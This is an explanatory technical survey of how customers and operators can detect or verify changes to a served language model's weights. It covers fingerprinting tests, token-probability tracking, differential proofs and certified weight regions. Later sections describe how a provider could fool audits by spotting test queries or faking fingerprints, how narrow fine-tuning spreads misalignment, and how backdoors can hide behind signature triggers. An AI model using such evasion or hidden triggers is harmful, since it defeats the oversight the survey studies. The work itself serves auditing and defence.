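A customer who can only send requests and read answers has neither the weights nor a proof from the company that holds them. The customer can still use statistical tests, often cheaply, to detect that something in the service has changed. These tests rarely show which parameter changed, and they can never show that all the others stayed the same. In the running example, a sensitive test would probably raise an alarm for version 42 because of the approved change to the attention matrix. It would raise the same alarm if the 37 stray normalization weights had changed too.

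### Different weights, same answers

Consider a tiny network with one input, x, and two hidden units:

y = 3 × max(0, 2x) + 5 × max(0, −x).

The first unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. The second has −1 and 5. If someone swaps the two units, the network becomes

y = 5 × max(0, −x) + 3 × max(0, 2x).

A bitwise comparison would show that all four stored weights have changed. But both versions give the same answer for every input, such as 24 when x is 4 and 20 when x is −4. The hidden units in a layer of 4,096 can be ordered in more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ ways. Reordering them could change how some sums round, but a customer would struggle to tell this from ordinary serving noise. Identical answers therefore don't show that the weights are identical.

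The same network shows why a changed answer rarely reveals which weight changed. If the output doubles for every positive input, the first incoming weight may have gone from 2 to 4, or the first outgoing weight from 3 to 6. Both changes produce the same output for every positive input.

Tests can also miss a change that affects only untested inputs. The second unit outputs zero whenever x is positive, so a customer who tests only positive numbers would miss a change in its outgoing weight from 5 to 500. Language models have too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ prompts of ten tokens. A model trained to misbehave on a secret phrase can pass any set of tests that leaves the phrase out.

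### Sensitive-Sample fingerprinting

*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) introduced inputs designed to expose changes in a model's weights. In the paper's scenario, a customer uploads an image classifier to a cloud provider and later wants to know whether anyone has altered it. The customer needs a copy of the weights to design the test images, but only API access to run the test.

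Some inputs reveal a change much better than others. If the first incoming weight in the tiny network rises from 2 to 2.01, the output rises by 0.03x for positive inputs, so an input of 100 shows the change ten times as clearly as an input of 10. For a real classifier, He and colleagues define the sensitivity of an image x as

S = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²,

which is the sum of the squared derivatives of every output with respect to every weight of interest. A program starts from an ordinary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels in the direction that increases S. It keeps the image close to the original so that the provider won't recognise it as a test. The customer stores each finished image with the correct output.

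One image may not be enough, because weights connected to an inactive hidden unit have no effect on the output. The method therefore generates many images (500 in the tests) and selects a few that together activate as many hidden units as possible.

The tests covered four kinds of tampering. The table gives the share of trials in which the change went unnoticed because every selected image still got its correct label.

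| Change to the model | 1 image | 3 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser misidentifies anyone wearing certain glasses | 5.93% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Traffic-sign classifier misreads stop signs | 12.26% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Traffic-sign classifier reads stop signs as a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Image classifier compressed to a quarter of its size | 48.93% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

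The claimed detection rate of above 99.95% is based on the last figure. Ordinary images were much less effective. To reduce the miss rate for the speed-limit attack to one in 100 million, He and colleagues needed 309 ordinary images but only three sensitive ones.

The 10,000 trials behind each of these rates apparently varied the choice of images but reused the same altered model, so the rates are weak evidence of how well the method detects alterations other than those in the table. The images were also optimised only for weights in the last layer, which all four attacks changed, so they might be less sensitive to an edit in an earlier layer.

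He and colleagues also claim that their method never raises a false alarm, because an unchanged classifier always gives the same output for the same image. But most language-model services can give different answers to the same input even when the weights stay the same. If tiny changes in the weights alter the answer to an input, tiny differences in rounding are likely to alter it too.

### Why identical weights give different answers

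Random sampling causes most of the variation, and a customer can largely remove it by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. Some variation remains because rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added, and that order can change when a model is split across processors. For example, BF16 values between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and the total is then 258. Processors usually add at higher precision, which makes these differences smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

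*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes several causes besides differences in hardware. The number of requests a server processes in a batch affects how it divides up the sums, and different kernels (the low-level routines that do the calculations) add numbers in different orders. Some models send each token to a few specialised subnetworks called experts, which have limited capacity, so other people's requests can affect which experts process a token.

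When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and all the text after that point can then differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, which ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a 235-billion-parameter model and got 80 different answers. The lab also showed that special kernels can make results identical on fixed hardware regardless of batch size. A verifier could then rerun a request and require an exact match, but a customer can't make a provider use these kernels.

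A test has to measure the noise in a model's answers to distinguish it from an update. A permutation test does this by comparing repeated answers from two periods. Suppose a customer collects ten measurements before a suspected update and ten after, and computes the gap between the two averages. A program then shuffles all twenty measurements into two random groups of ten and computes the gap again, thousands of times. If only 0.3% of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, noise is an unlikely explanation.

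The customer chooses the false-alarm rate by setting a cutoff. At a 1% rate, hourly tests of an unchanged service produce about 88 false alarms a year, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter cutoff. The samples also have to cover the service's normal variation. If all the "before" samples come from a quiet night and all the "after" samples from a busy afternoon, a difference in batch size may look like an update.

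### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of complete answers. In their main experiments, they used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each model. Their program measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then computes

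average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B,

where A and B are the two collections. If both come from the same model, answers should be about as similar between the collections as within them, so the result should be close to zero.

The test detected a typical change, such as quantization or a hidden watermark in the text, 77.4% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

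In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) that offered Meta's Llama models. They compared the endpoints' answers with those from Meta's published weights and flagged 11 endpoints, for less than $1 per audit. The test had a false-alarm rate of 1%, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected among the 31. One provider's version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave answers that differed from those of the published weights about as much as the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. The test can't determine what caused a difference, such as quantization or a faulty setting.

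Two models can differ even when the measured distance between them is zero. Suppose one model answers "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, while another answers "red bus" half the time and "blue car" the other half. The models never give the same answer, but they use the same words at the same frequencies in each position, so the measured distance is zero.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

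Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the most likely next tokens. These carry much more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note that other researchers have used log probabilities to recover a model's final projection layer, a rare case in which outsiders could identify particular weights.

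Their own method needs very little data. It sends the letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. After ten requests in each period, it averages each token's log probabilities, computes the mean absolute difference between the periods, and runs a permutation test.

To measure sensitivity, they made 290 altered versions of five open models. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one (0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect). Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670 on the same models. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $146 with complete answers.

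LoRA updates were harder to detect. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, one step of LoRA training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning. This is a serious weakness for checking partial updates, because operators often make them with LoRA.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only if the measured difference exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They also compared whole days, which should even out differences in traffic between day and night. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two providers declined to give details and two others didn't reply, so the false-alarm rate in real use is unknown.

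The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, though the pattern of changes occasionally hints at the cause. At one endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means the provider had changed the tokenizer. The method also requires log probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

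### Prompts on the border between two tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) achieves similar sensitivity without log probabilities. Its method, B3IT, uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely first output token.

The advantage of a tie follows from how temperature works. If only two tokens are in contention and the first one's score is higher by g, the software picks it with probability

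p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where T is the temperature. For a tie, g is 0 and p is 50%. Suppose an update raises g to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises only to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the answers change from an even mixture to nearly always the same token. For an ordinary prompt with a gap of 1, the software picks the same token almost every time at low temperature, both before and after the update, so the change is invisible.

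Exact ties for the most likely token should be extremely rare in theory, but limited precision and serving noise make them fairly easy to find. The program sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. It then samples each selected prompt 50 times to record the normal mix of answers, and later checks for changes by sampling five prompts three times each.

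Three samples of one prompt are weak evidence of a change. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same answer all three times in 25% of cases. With five such prompts, an alarm triggered by three matching answers to any one of them would go off 76% of the time on an unchanged model, while an alarm that required three matching answers to every prompt would go off only 0.1% of the time. B3IT measures how far each prompt's answers have moved from their usual mix and averages the results over the prompts.

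In tests on altered open models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.90 overall and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One matched a public changelog entry in which the provider reported redirecting requests to a different model. This confirms that B3IT can detect a large change on a live service, but not that it can detect small updates there.

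### Rerunning the model to check an answer

An auditor who has the approved weights as well as the provider's answers can run a stronger test by feeding those answers through a trusted copy of the model. This suits open models, or an operator checking its own servers. The auditor still has to allow for serving noise.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also requires the provider's help. For every 32 tokens, the provider sends a 258-byte fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer. Rounding noise affects large values less than small ones. The verifier recomputes the values and compares them. Across different GPUs, attention kernels and ways of splitting the model, at most 28 of the 128 values had a different exponent. When someone secretly added a system prompt, at least 67 did. A limit of 38 therefore separated the runs with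 an added prompt from the others without error.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after examining error statistics from their own tests. They acknowledge that slight fine-tuning and minor prompt edits are much harder to detect. The fingerprint also doesn't show how the provider chose the tokens, so a provider could write the answer with a small, cheap model, then run the finished text through the approved model to produce a valid fingerprint.

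In Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, the provider and verifier use the same random seed to choose tokens. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match. When they differ, the verifier measures how much higher its own choice scored than the provider's, and averages this over many tokens. Detecting 4-bit quantization took about 300 tokens, and detecting 8-bit compression of the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000. A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values and can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens.

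The verifier sets the alarm threshold from honest runs on every acceptable combination of hardware and software. More variety makes false alarms less likely but can hide real changes. Pooling runs from two GPU types stopped the basic test from reliably detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one 30-billion-parameter model. Running the same model in different serving software produced differences about as large as those from 8-bit compression, so Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of the main baseline. Someone has to decide how much variation to accept, and changes smaller than that can go undetected, as they can with grail's fingerprints.

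| Method | What the tester needs | Data per check | Smallest change detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers | About 250 answers | 42 steps of fine-tuning | Set at 5% in simulations and 1% in live tests |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 one-token answers | One step of full fine-tuning | Unknown in live use |
| B3IT | Answers at low temperature | 15 one-token answers | One step of fine-tuning | Unknown in live use |
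| TOPLOC | Weights and provider's fingerprints | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | A short added system prompt | None in its tests |
| Token-DiFR | Weights and a shared seed | 300 to 5,000 tokens | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, on matching hardware | Scored at rates up to 1% |

### Providers that recognise test queries

All these tests assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. A dishonest provider could identify the tests and send them to the old model, and all other requests to the new one. An hourly request for one token after the letter "x" would be easy to recognise. The provider could also store old answers to short prompts and replay them. An alarm would still be good evidence of a change, but a long run without alarms would show only that responses to the tests had stayed the same.

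Providers can also block tests, perhaps unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, requests for GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, which ruled out the cheapest form of log-probability tracking there. OpenAI's own API still accepted one-token requests.

Token-DiFR has a similar weakness when the provider doesn't share its random seed. The verifier can then check only answers generated at temperature zero, so a provider could run the approved model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

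*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider it calls adversarial, which substitutes another model for only some requests. If the provider does this at random for 10% of requests, a check of 15 requests has a 21% chance of never reaching the other model. The paper recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Customers can do this by drawing prompts from their own work, as the test of Gao and colleagues allows, although longer prompts cost more. But these tests also need several answers to the same prompt, and the repetition could reveal the tests to the provider.

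A verifier with the weights can avoid this problem by choosing what to check after the provider has answered. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with the help of untrusted computers, which submit TOPLOC fingerprints with all their answers. Validators can then check a random selection. Since nobody knows in advance which answers the validators will choose, a computer that cheats on any answer risks a penalty.

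## Testing whether behaviour changed only as intended

An update can pass every check on a model's weights and settings and still worsen answers that nobody meant to change. To look for such side effects, an operator can try to prove mathematically that some behaviour stayed the same, or compare answers from the old and new versions on a sample of tasks. A proof covers every input in a chosen range, but current methods handle only small networks or small parts of large ones, so nearly all the evidence for a language model has to come from samples.

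### How one changed weight affects other answers

Consider a tiny network that decides whether to refuse a request. Its first input, x₁, measures how much the request sounds like a question about making drugs, and x₂ measures how much medical language it contains. Two hidden units combine them:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The refusal score is 2h₁ + h₂, the answer score is h₁ + 2h₂, and the network takes the action with the higher score. The old network answers a drug-making request, which has inputs (2, 1), but the operator wants it to refuse. Raising the first weight from 2 to 3 makes the network refuse, and the other seven weights stay the same.

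| Request | Inputs | h₁ | Refusal score | Answer score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a drug | (2, 1) | 2 → 4 | 7 → 11 | 8 → 10 | Now refuses |
| Safe dose of a medicine | (1, 0.4) | 1.2 → 2.2 | 3.8 → 5.8 | 4 → 5 | Now refuses |
| Side effects of a medicine | (1, 1) | 0 → 1 | 2 → 4 | 4 → 5 | Still answers |
| Results of a clinical trial | (1, 3) | 0 → 0 | 4 → 4 | 8 → 8 | Still answers |

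The network now also refuses to give a safe dose. The weights that carry h₁ to the two scores haven't changed, but they multiply a larger number. For the question about side effects, h₁ used to be zero, so those weights had no influence. Now they do, and the answer score exceeds the other score by 1 instead of 2. A test that records only the final decision would find no change on this question, although another update of the same kind could change the decision.

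A smaller edit to the same weight wouldn't help, because the network refuses the drug-making request only if the weight is above 2.5 and answers the dose question only if the weight is below 2.2. The operator would have to change other weights as well. A language model has far more weights to adjust, but each one also affects far more requests.

### Why a limit on the weights says little about the answers

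A Lipschitz bound limits how far a model's outputs can move when its weights change:

‖f(x; W*) − f(x; W0)‖ ≤ L‖Δ‖.

Here f(x; W) is the model's output for input x, and ‖Δ‖ is the overall size of the drift. The constant L is the most the output can change per unit of drift, for any input and any weights in the range considered. If L were small, a size limit in the declaration would also limit the change in behaviour.

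In the tiny network, adding 1 to the edited weight moves the two scores by at most 2x₁ and x₁. If x₁ can be as large as 3, L for this weight is 3√5, or about 6.7. The actual movement was 4.5 for the drug-making request and zero for the clinical trial, so the bound is loose but still informative.

This bound is usually useless for deep networks. The simplest way to calculate L is to multiply together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch its input. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter example model has 32 layers, and each can at most double a difference. A change in layer 20 passes through 12 more layers, so it could grow 4,096 times. Version 42 changed 3.9 million weights by up to 0.011 each, so ‖Δ‖ could be as high as about 22. Even if layer 20 adds no stretching, the bound allows the outputs to move by about 89,000. The scores a language model gives to candidate tokens usually differ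 by tens at most, so the bound is too loose to rule out any realistic change.

Real changes are much smaller. The calculation assumes that every layer receives the difference in exactly the direction it stretches most, which rarely happens.

The bound works better for the last layer, because no later layers can magnify the change. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, give a condition under which an old safety proof stays valid:

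‖Δ‖ ≤ m / (‖C‖ × η).

Here m is the margin by which the old network passed, C is the list of coefficients that defines the property, and η is the largest possible size of the last layer's input. For a property that compares two output scores, ‖C‖ is about 1.4. If m is 2 and η is 10, the last layer can change by up to 0.14 in total without invalidating the proof.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

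A network verifier calculates the range of outputs that a range of inputs can produce. Comparing an old network with a new one by subtracting their output ranges does not use the fact that the two networks are nearly identical.

A small network from Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, shows how much this matters. Its output is

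y = 0.4 max(0, 0.2x₁ − 0.7x₂ − 0.1) + 0.6 max(0, 0.8x₁ − 0.8x₂).

For inputs between −1 and 1, the output y lies between 0 and 1.28. If an update raises the weight of 0.6 to 0.61, the new output lies between 0 and 1.296. Subtracting the ranges shows only that the two versions' outputs differ by less than 1.3.

Differential verification tracks the difference between the old and new networks through each layer. Here only the second unit's outgoing weight changed, and that unit's value is between 0 and 1.6, so the new output exceeds the old one by at most 0.01 × 1.6 = 0.016. This bound is about 80 times tighter.

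*ReluDiff* (2020), an early tool of this kind, pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and processes both networks in step. If the bound it computes is too loose, it divides the input range and tries again on each part. Paulsen (2020) reports in *NeuroDiff* that tighter approximations made the method many orders of magnitude faster.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives the example of two identical networks. Analysing each network separately accumulates approximation errors from layer to layer, but if the difference between them is tracked directly, it stays at exactly zero. Tracking the difference suits partial updates well because, if an edit begins in layer 20, the first 19 layers contribute no difference and no error.

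The choice of property also affects how well the method works. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) studies pruned networks, which have had some of their weights or units removed. It finds that differential reasoning helps with some definitions of equivalence but not others. It also proposes a definition based on the network's confidence, which can cover large parts of the input space instead of small areas around chosen examples.

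Deciding exactly whether two networks give the same output for every input is hard in the worst case. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies the problem as co-NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, x). No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, so practical tools approximate and sometimes can't give an answer.

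Most of this work deals with networks much simpler than language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the difference between a feedforward layer of a language model and a simpler substitute, but only for one layer and one text sample at a time. The bound doesn't extend to the model's answers.

### Reusing the old proof

An operator may already have proved that the old network satisfies some property, such as giving an image the same label after small changes to its pixels. Proving the property from scratch after each update wastes much of that earlier work.

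These proofs proceed by cases. A ReLU unit is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it outputs zero, and it is linear in each case. A network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, far too many to check, so the verifier first tries to prove the property with approximations. Where that fails, it splits on one unit, tries to prove the on and off cases separately, and keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. The record of splits forms a tree.

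Ugare and colleagues built a tool, IVAN, that starts the new proof from the old tree. It also drops splits that helped little and tries the most useful ones first. In their example, the proof for the original network took nine rounds of analysis. The proof for the updated network took five when it started from the old tree, and three when IVAN also removed an unhelpful split. IVAN still checks every case on the new network, so an unsuitable tree slows the proof but can't make a false property pass.

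The tests covered networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons, mostly after quantization to 16 or 8 bits. By geometric mean, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a conventional verifier on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. In the best case, it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a factor of 43. It was sometimes slightly slower on easy properties, but those took little time anyway.

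The speed advantage of reusing the proof shrinks as the edit grows. Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random by up to a fixed percentage. The table shows IVAN's speed relative to the conventional verifier, so values below 1 mean that reusing the proof made verification slower.

| Image classifier | Neurons | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
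| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photos, convolutional | 4,852 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photos, wide | 6,244 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photos, deep | 6,756 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

According to Ugare and colleagues, even the 2% change is larger overall than practical updates such as quantization and fine-tuning usually make.

Yang and colleagues take a similar approach with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for an input that satisfies all the equations describing the network but breaks the property. Their tool, DeepInc, records why each branch of the old search failed and checks whether the same reason still applies. In tests on five collision-avoidance networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, DeepInc was faster in 81% of cases and took about half as long in total.

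DeepInc kept its advantage for weight changes of up to 5%, the largest that Yang and colleagues tried. Whether it was slower depended more on how the edit affected the network than on the edit's size. In the slower cases that had a counterexample, for example, the counterexample had moved to a different branch, so the solver wasted time searching the old one. In every test, the property either held both before and after the edit or failed both times, so the results don't show how DeepInc performs when an update breaks a property, which is the case an operator most needs to catch.

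*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that speeds up verification by as much as 1.9 times. It records impossible combinations of unit states in one run and reuses them in a later one. The proof that this is safe requires the network to be the same in both runs, so it no longer applies once any weight is edited, and the method doesn't yet help with updates.

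### Certifying a region of weights in advance

An operator could instead find a safe range of weights, then allow any update that stays inside it. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) give each weight an interval around its current value. A program enlarges the intervals as far as it can while proving that accuracy on an earlier task stays above a chosen minimum. During later training, the program moves any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest edge. The guarantee holds for any data or training method used in the update.

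The proof uses interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, layer by layer. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model once. In *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026), a classifier passes the test if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class by a set margin.

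This test can reject a safe region. Suppose the first weight in the refusal network may vary from 1.9 to 2.1. For the question about a safe dose, h₁ then varies from 1.1 to 1.3. The refusal score can be as high as 4.0 and the answer score as low as 3.9, so the test fails. But those extremes occur at different values of the weight. At any single value in the interval, the answer score exceeds the refusal score by at least 0.1, so the network always answers.

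Such errors grow as they pass through more layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that in a deep network the early layers may get intervals so narrow that they are effectively frozen. That limits the models for which the method is useful:

| Model | Weights with certified intervals |
|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | All three layers |
| ResNet18, a photo classifier | The last layer only |
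| Embedding models from OpenAI and others | A single linear layer on top of the frozen model |
| Policies for two grid-world games | The policy network |

The certificates for embedding models cover classifiers for hate speech and sentiment. In these systems, a language model turns text into a list of numbers, and only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input can change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that the method could in principle apply to models of any size, but they don't demonstrate a certificate for the internal layers of a language model.

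The last row comes from *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), which extends the method to reinforcement learning. In one of its games, a player must cross a frozen lake without falling through holes. The researchers list every position from which some move is dangerous, along with the safe moves from each, and certify a region of weights in which the policy always picks a safe move. Later training can't break this rule if the weights stay inside that region. When they trained with a common method that only discourages changes to important weights, the policy lost some of its safe behaviour. They can list the dangerous positions because the grid is small, but nobody can list every conversation in which a chatbot might say something dangerous.

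Freezing some weights can leave more room for the others to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a little data from the next task to choose which 82.5% of the digit classifier's weights to freeze. Average accuracy on that task rose from 20% to 73%, although the results varied widely between runs. This is encouraging for partial updates, which freeze most of the weights anyway.

An exact check over a region of weights is harder than one over a range of inputs. If only the inputs vary, the weights are fixed numbers, and a network without ReLU units is easy to analyse. But if the weights in two successive layers can vary, the calculation multiplies unknowns together. Wurm proves that this makes the problem complete for ∃ℝ, a complexity class concerning polynomial equations in real numbers, even for networks without ReLU units and for very narrow intervals. This is a worst-case result,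 so some networks may still be easy to check.

### Evidence that narrow updates spread

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that fine-tuning quickly erodes the safeguards of language models, even when the people doing it have no harmful intent. Training a model on customer-service conversations may therefore make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the training data contains no harmful examples.

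In emergent misalignment, a model trained on harmful examples from one narrow subject starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) builds on a 2025 experiment that produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest rank possible. On a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 numbers, about one for every 850,000 weights in the example model. The adapter would satisfy Shang and colleagues' policy, which limits a change to rank 8.

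The low rank is somewhat misleading about the size of the change, because the adapter's output is also multiplied by a scaling factor. *An Emergent Mirage* sets the scaling parameter to 256 for its rank-1 adapter and 64 for its rank-32 adapter. If the software follows the usual rule of dividing this parameter by the rank, it multiplies the rank-1 adapter's output by 256 and the rank-32 adapter's by 2. A declaration that limits the rank should therefore also limit the size of the merged change.

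Researchers still disagree about how reliably the effect occurs. *An Emergent Mirage* examines whether it is robust, and trains the same 14-billion-parameter model in two different orders to test whether the order matters. An operator can't assume that a narrow update will or won't spread in this way, and has to test each one.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives an example of such a test. The researchers train an adapter on one subject, then ask the model questions about that subject and a separate set of broad questions, collecting four answers to each broad question. Training an adapter takes 20 to 75 minutes on a single GPU, so an operator could train several versions and compare their side effects. To repair a harmful model, the researchers merge the first adapter into it and train a second adapter on good examples. An operator who made this repair would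 be making another partial update, which could have its own side effects.

Even smaller edits can do damage, as with the super weights in OLMo-7B and the brevity instruction in Claude Code's system prompt.

### Comparing old and new answers

Suppose an update should change only the style of a model's refusals. The operator can prepare three sets of questions before anyone sees the new model's answers:

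- Harmful requests, which the model should still refuse, but in the new style.
- Harmless requests that resemble them, such as a question about the safe dose of a medicine.
- Unrelated tasks, such as programming, arithmetic and translation.

Both versions answer every question with the system prompt, chat template and settings that users will get. The operator then compares the two answers to each question. An average score can hide large changes in both directions, as in this invented result for 2,000 unrelated tasks:

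| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,640 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 64 | 236 |

Of 2,000 tasks, the old version got 1,700 right and the new one 1,704, so accuracy rose from 85% to 85.2%. But 60 tasks that used to work now fail. If 40 of them involve converting units, the update has probably damaged that skill, even though gains elsewhere make up for it in the total. The operator should read the newly wrong answers, because a clumsy translation and a tenfold error in a dose each count as one failure, though they differ in seriousness.

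Pairing the answers also makes small declines easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 2,000 answers, 40 are newly wrong and 15 are newly right, so accuracy falls by 1.25 percentage points. If the operator had tested each version on a different set of 2,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1 points, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large. Pairing limits the comparison to the 55 tasks where one version was right and the other wrong. If both versions were equally accurate, a split as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur by chance less than once in 500 comparisons.

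Some newly wrong answers after an update come from random sampling. To measure how many, the operator can run the old version twice and compare the results. If 50 answers are right the first time and wrong the second, then 60 such changes between the old and new versions are unremarkable. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this noise, but then the test doesn't match what users get at the normal temperature.

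Repeated runs show which individual tasks got worse. Suppose the old version gets a task right in nine of ten runs and the new one in two of ten. If the two versions were equally good at the task, a drop this large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. That is convincing for one task chosen in advance, but 2,000 tasks could produce several such drops by chance alone. The operator should rerun the tasks that show large drops and judge them only on the fresh results.

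Suppose version 42 changes both an attention matrix and the default temperature. If its answers get worse, the operator can help separate the causes by testing the new weights at the old temperature and the old weights at the new temperature. With both versions, the operator can also run the same text through each and compare the probabilities they give to every token. A large shift on text unrelated to the update is a warning, even if the final answers haven't changed yet.

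### How many tests are enough

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. A service that gives a million answers a day could still produce up to 1,000 bad ones. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

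Even a few failures raise the limit noticeably:

| Failures in 3,000 tests | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, for their certificates. It adds a margin of √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) to the observed failure rate, where β is the accepted chance of error and N is the number of tests. For 3,000 tests and a β of 5%, the margin is 2.2 percentage points. The formula also works for scores between 0 and 1. For rare failures, however, the exact calculation gives a much tighter limit.

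These limits apply only to the mix of requests from which the tests were drawn. If 60 of 3,000 tests (2%) concern medicine and all 60 pass, the upper limit for medical questions is 4.9%. To lower it to 0.1%, an operator needs a separate set of about 3,000 medical tests. The limits can also become out of date if users start asking different kinds of questions.

The tests also have to be independent. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 questions make 3,000 tests, but if the model tends to pass or fail all the rewordings of a question together, they provide little more evidence than 100 tests would, and the limit is close to 3%. Similarly, ten answers to the same question provide more evidence about that question than about the service as a whole.

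If the operator finds five failures, adjusts the update until they disappear and runs the same 3,000 tests again, a perfect score no longer supports a 0.1% limit on the failure rate. The operator has fitted the update to those tests and needs new ones. If another language model marks the answers and misses one failure in five, a perfect score on 3,000 new tests supports a limit of 0.125% rather than 0.1%.

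### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger, so random tests are very unlikely to find it. Theory suggests that finding a backdoor by examining the weights can be impossible in practice.

Wurm describes a result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who prove that someone can plant a backdoor so that no efficient program can tell the resulting network from an honestly trained one. One way to hide the trigger is to make the model misbehave only when part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest. The holder of the private key can produce such inputs at will, while anyone else could test the model for centuries without finding one. Hiding the backdoor from someone who can read the weights is harder, because the part of the network that checks the signature must also look ordinary.

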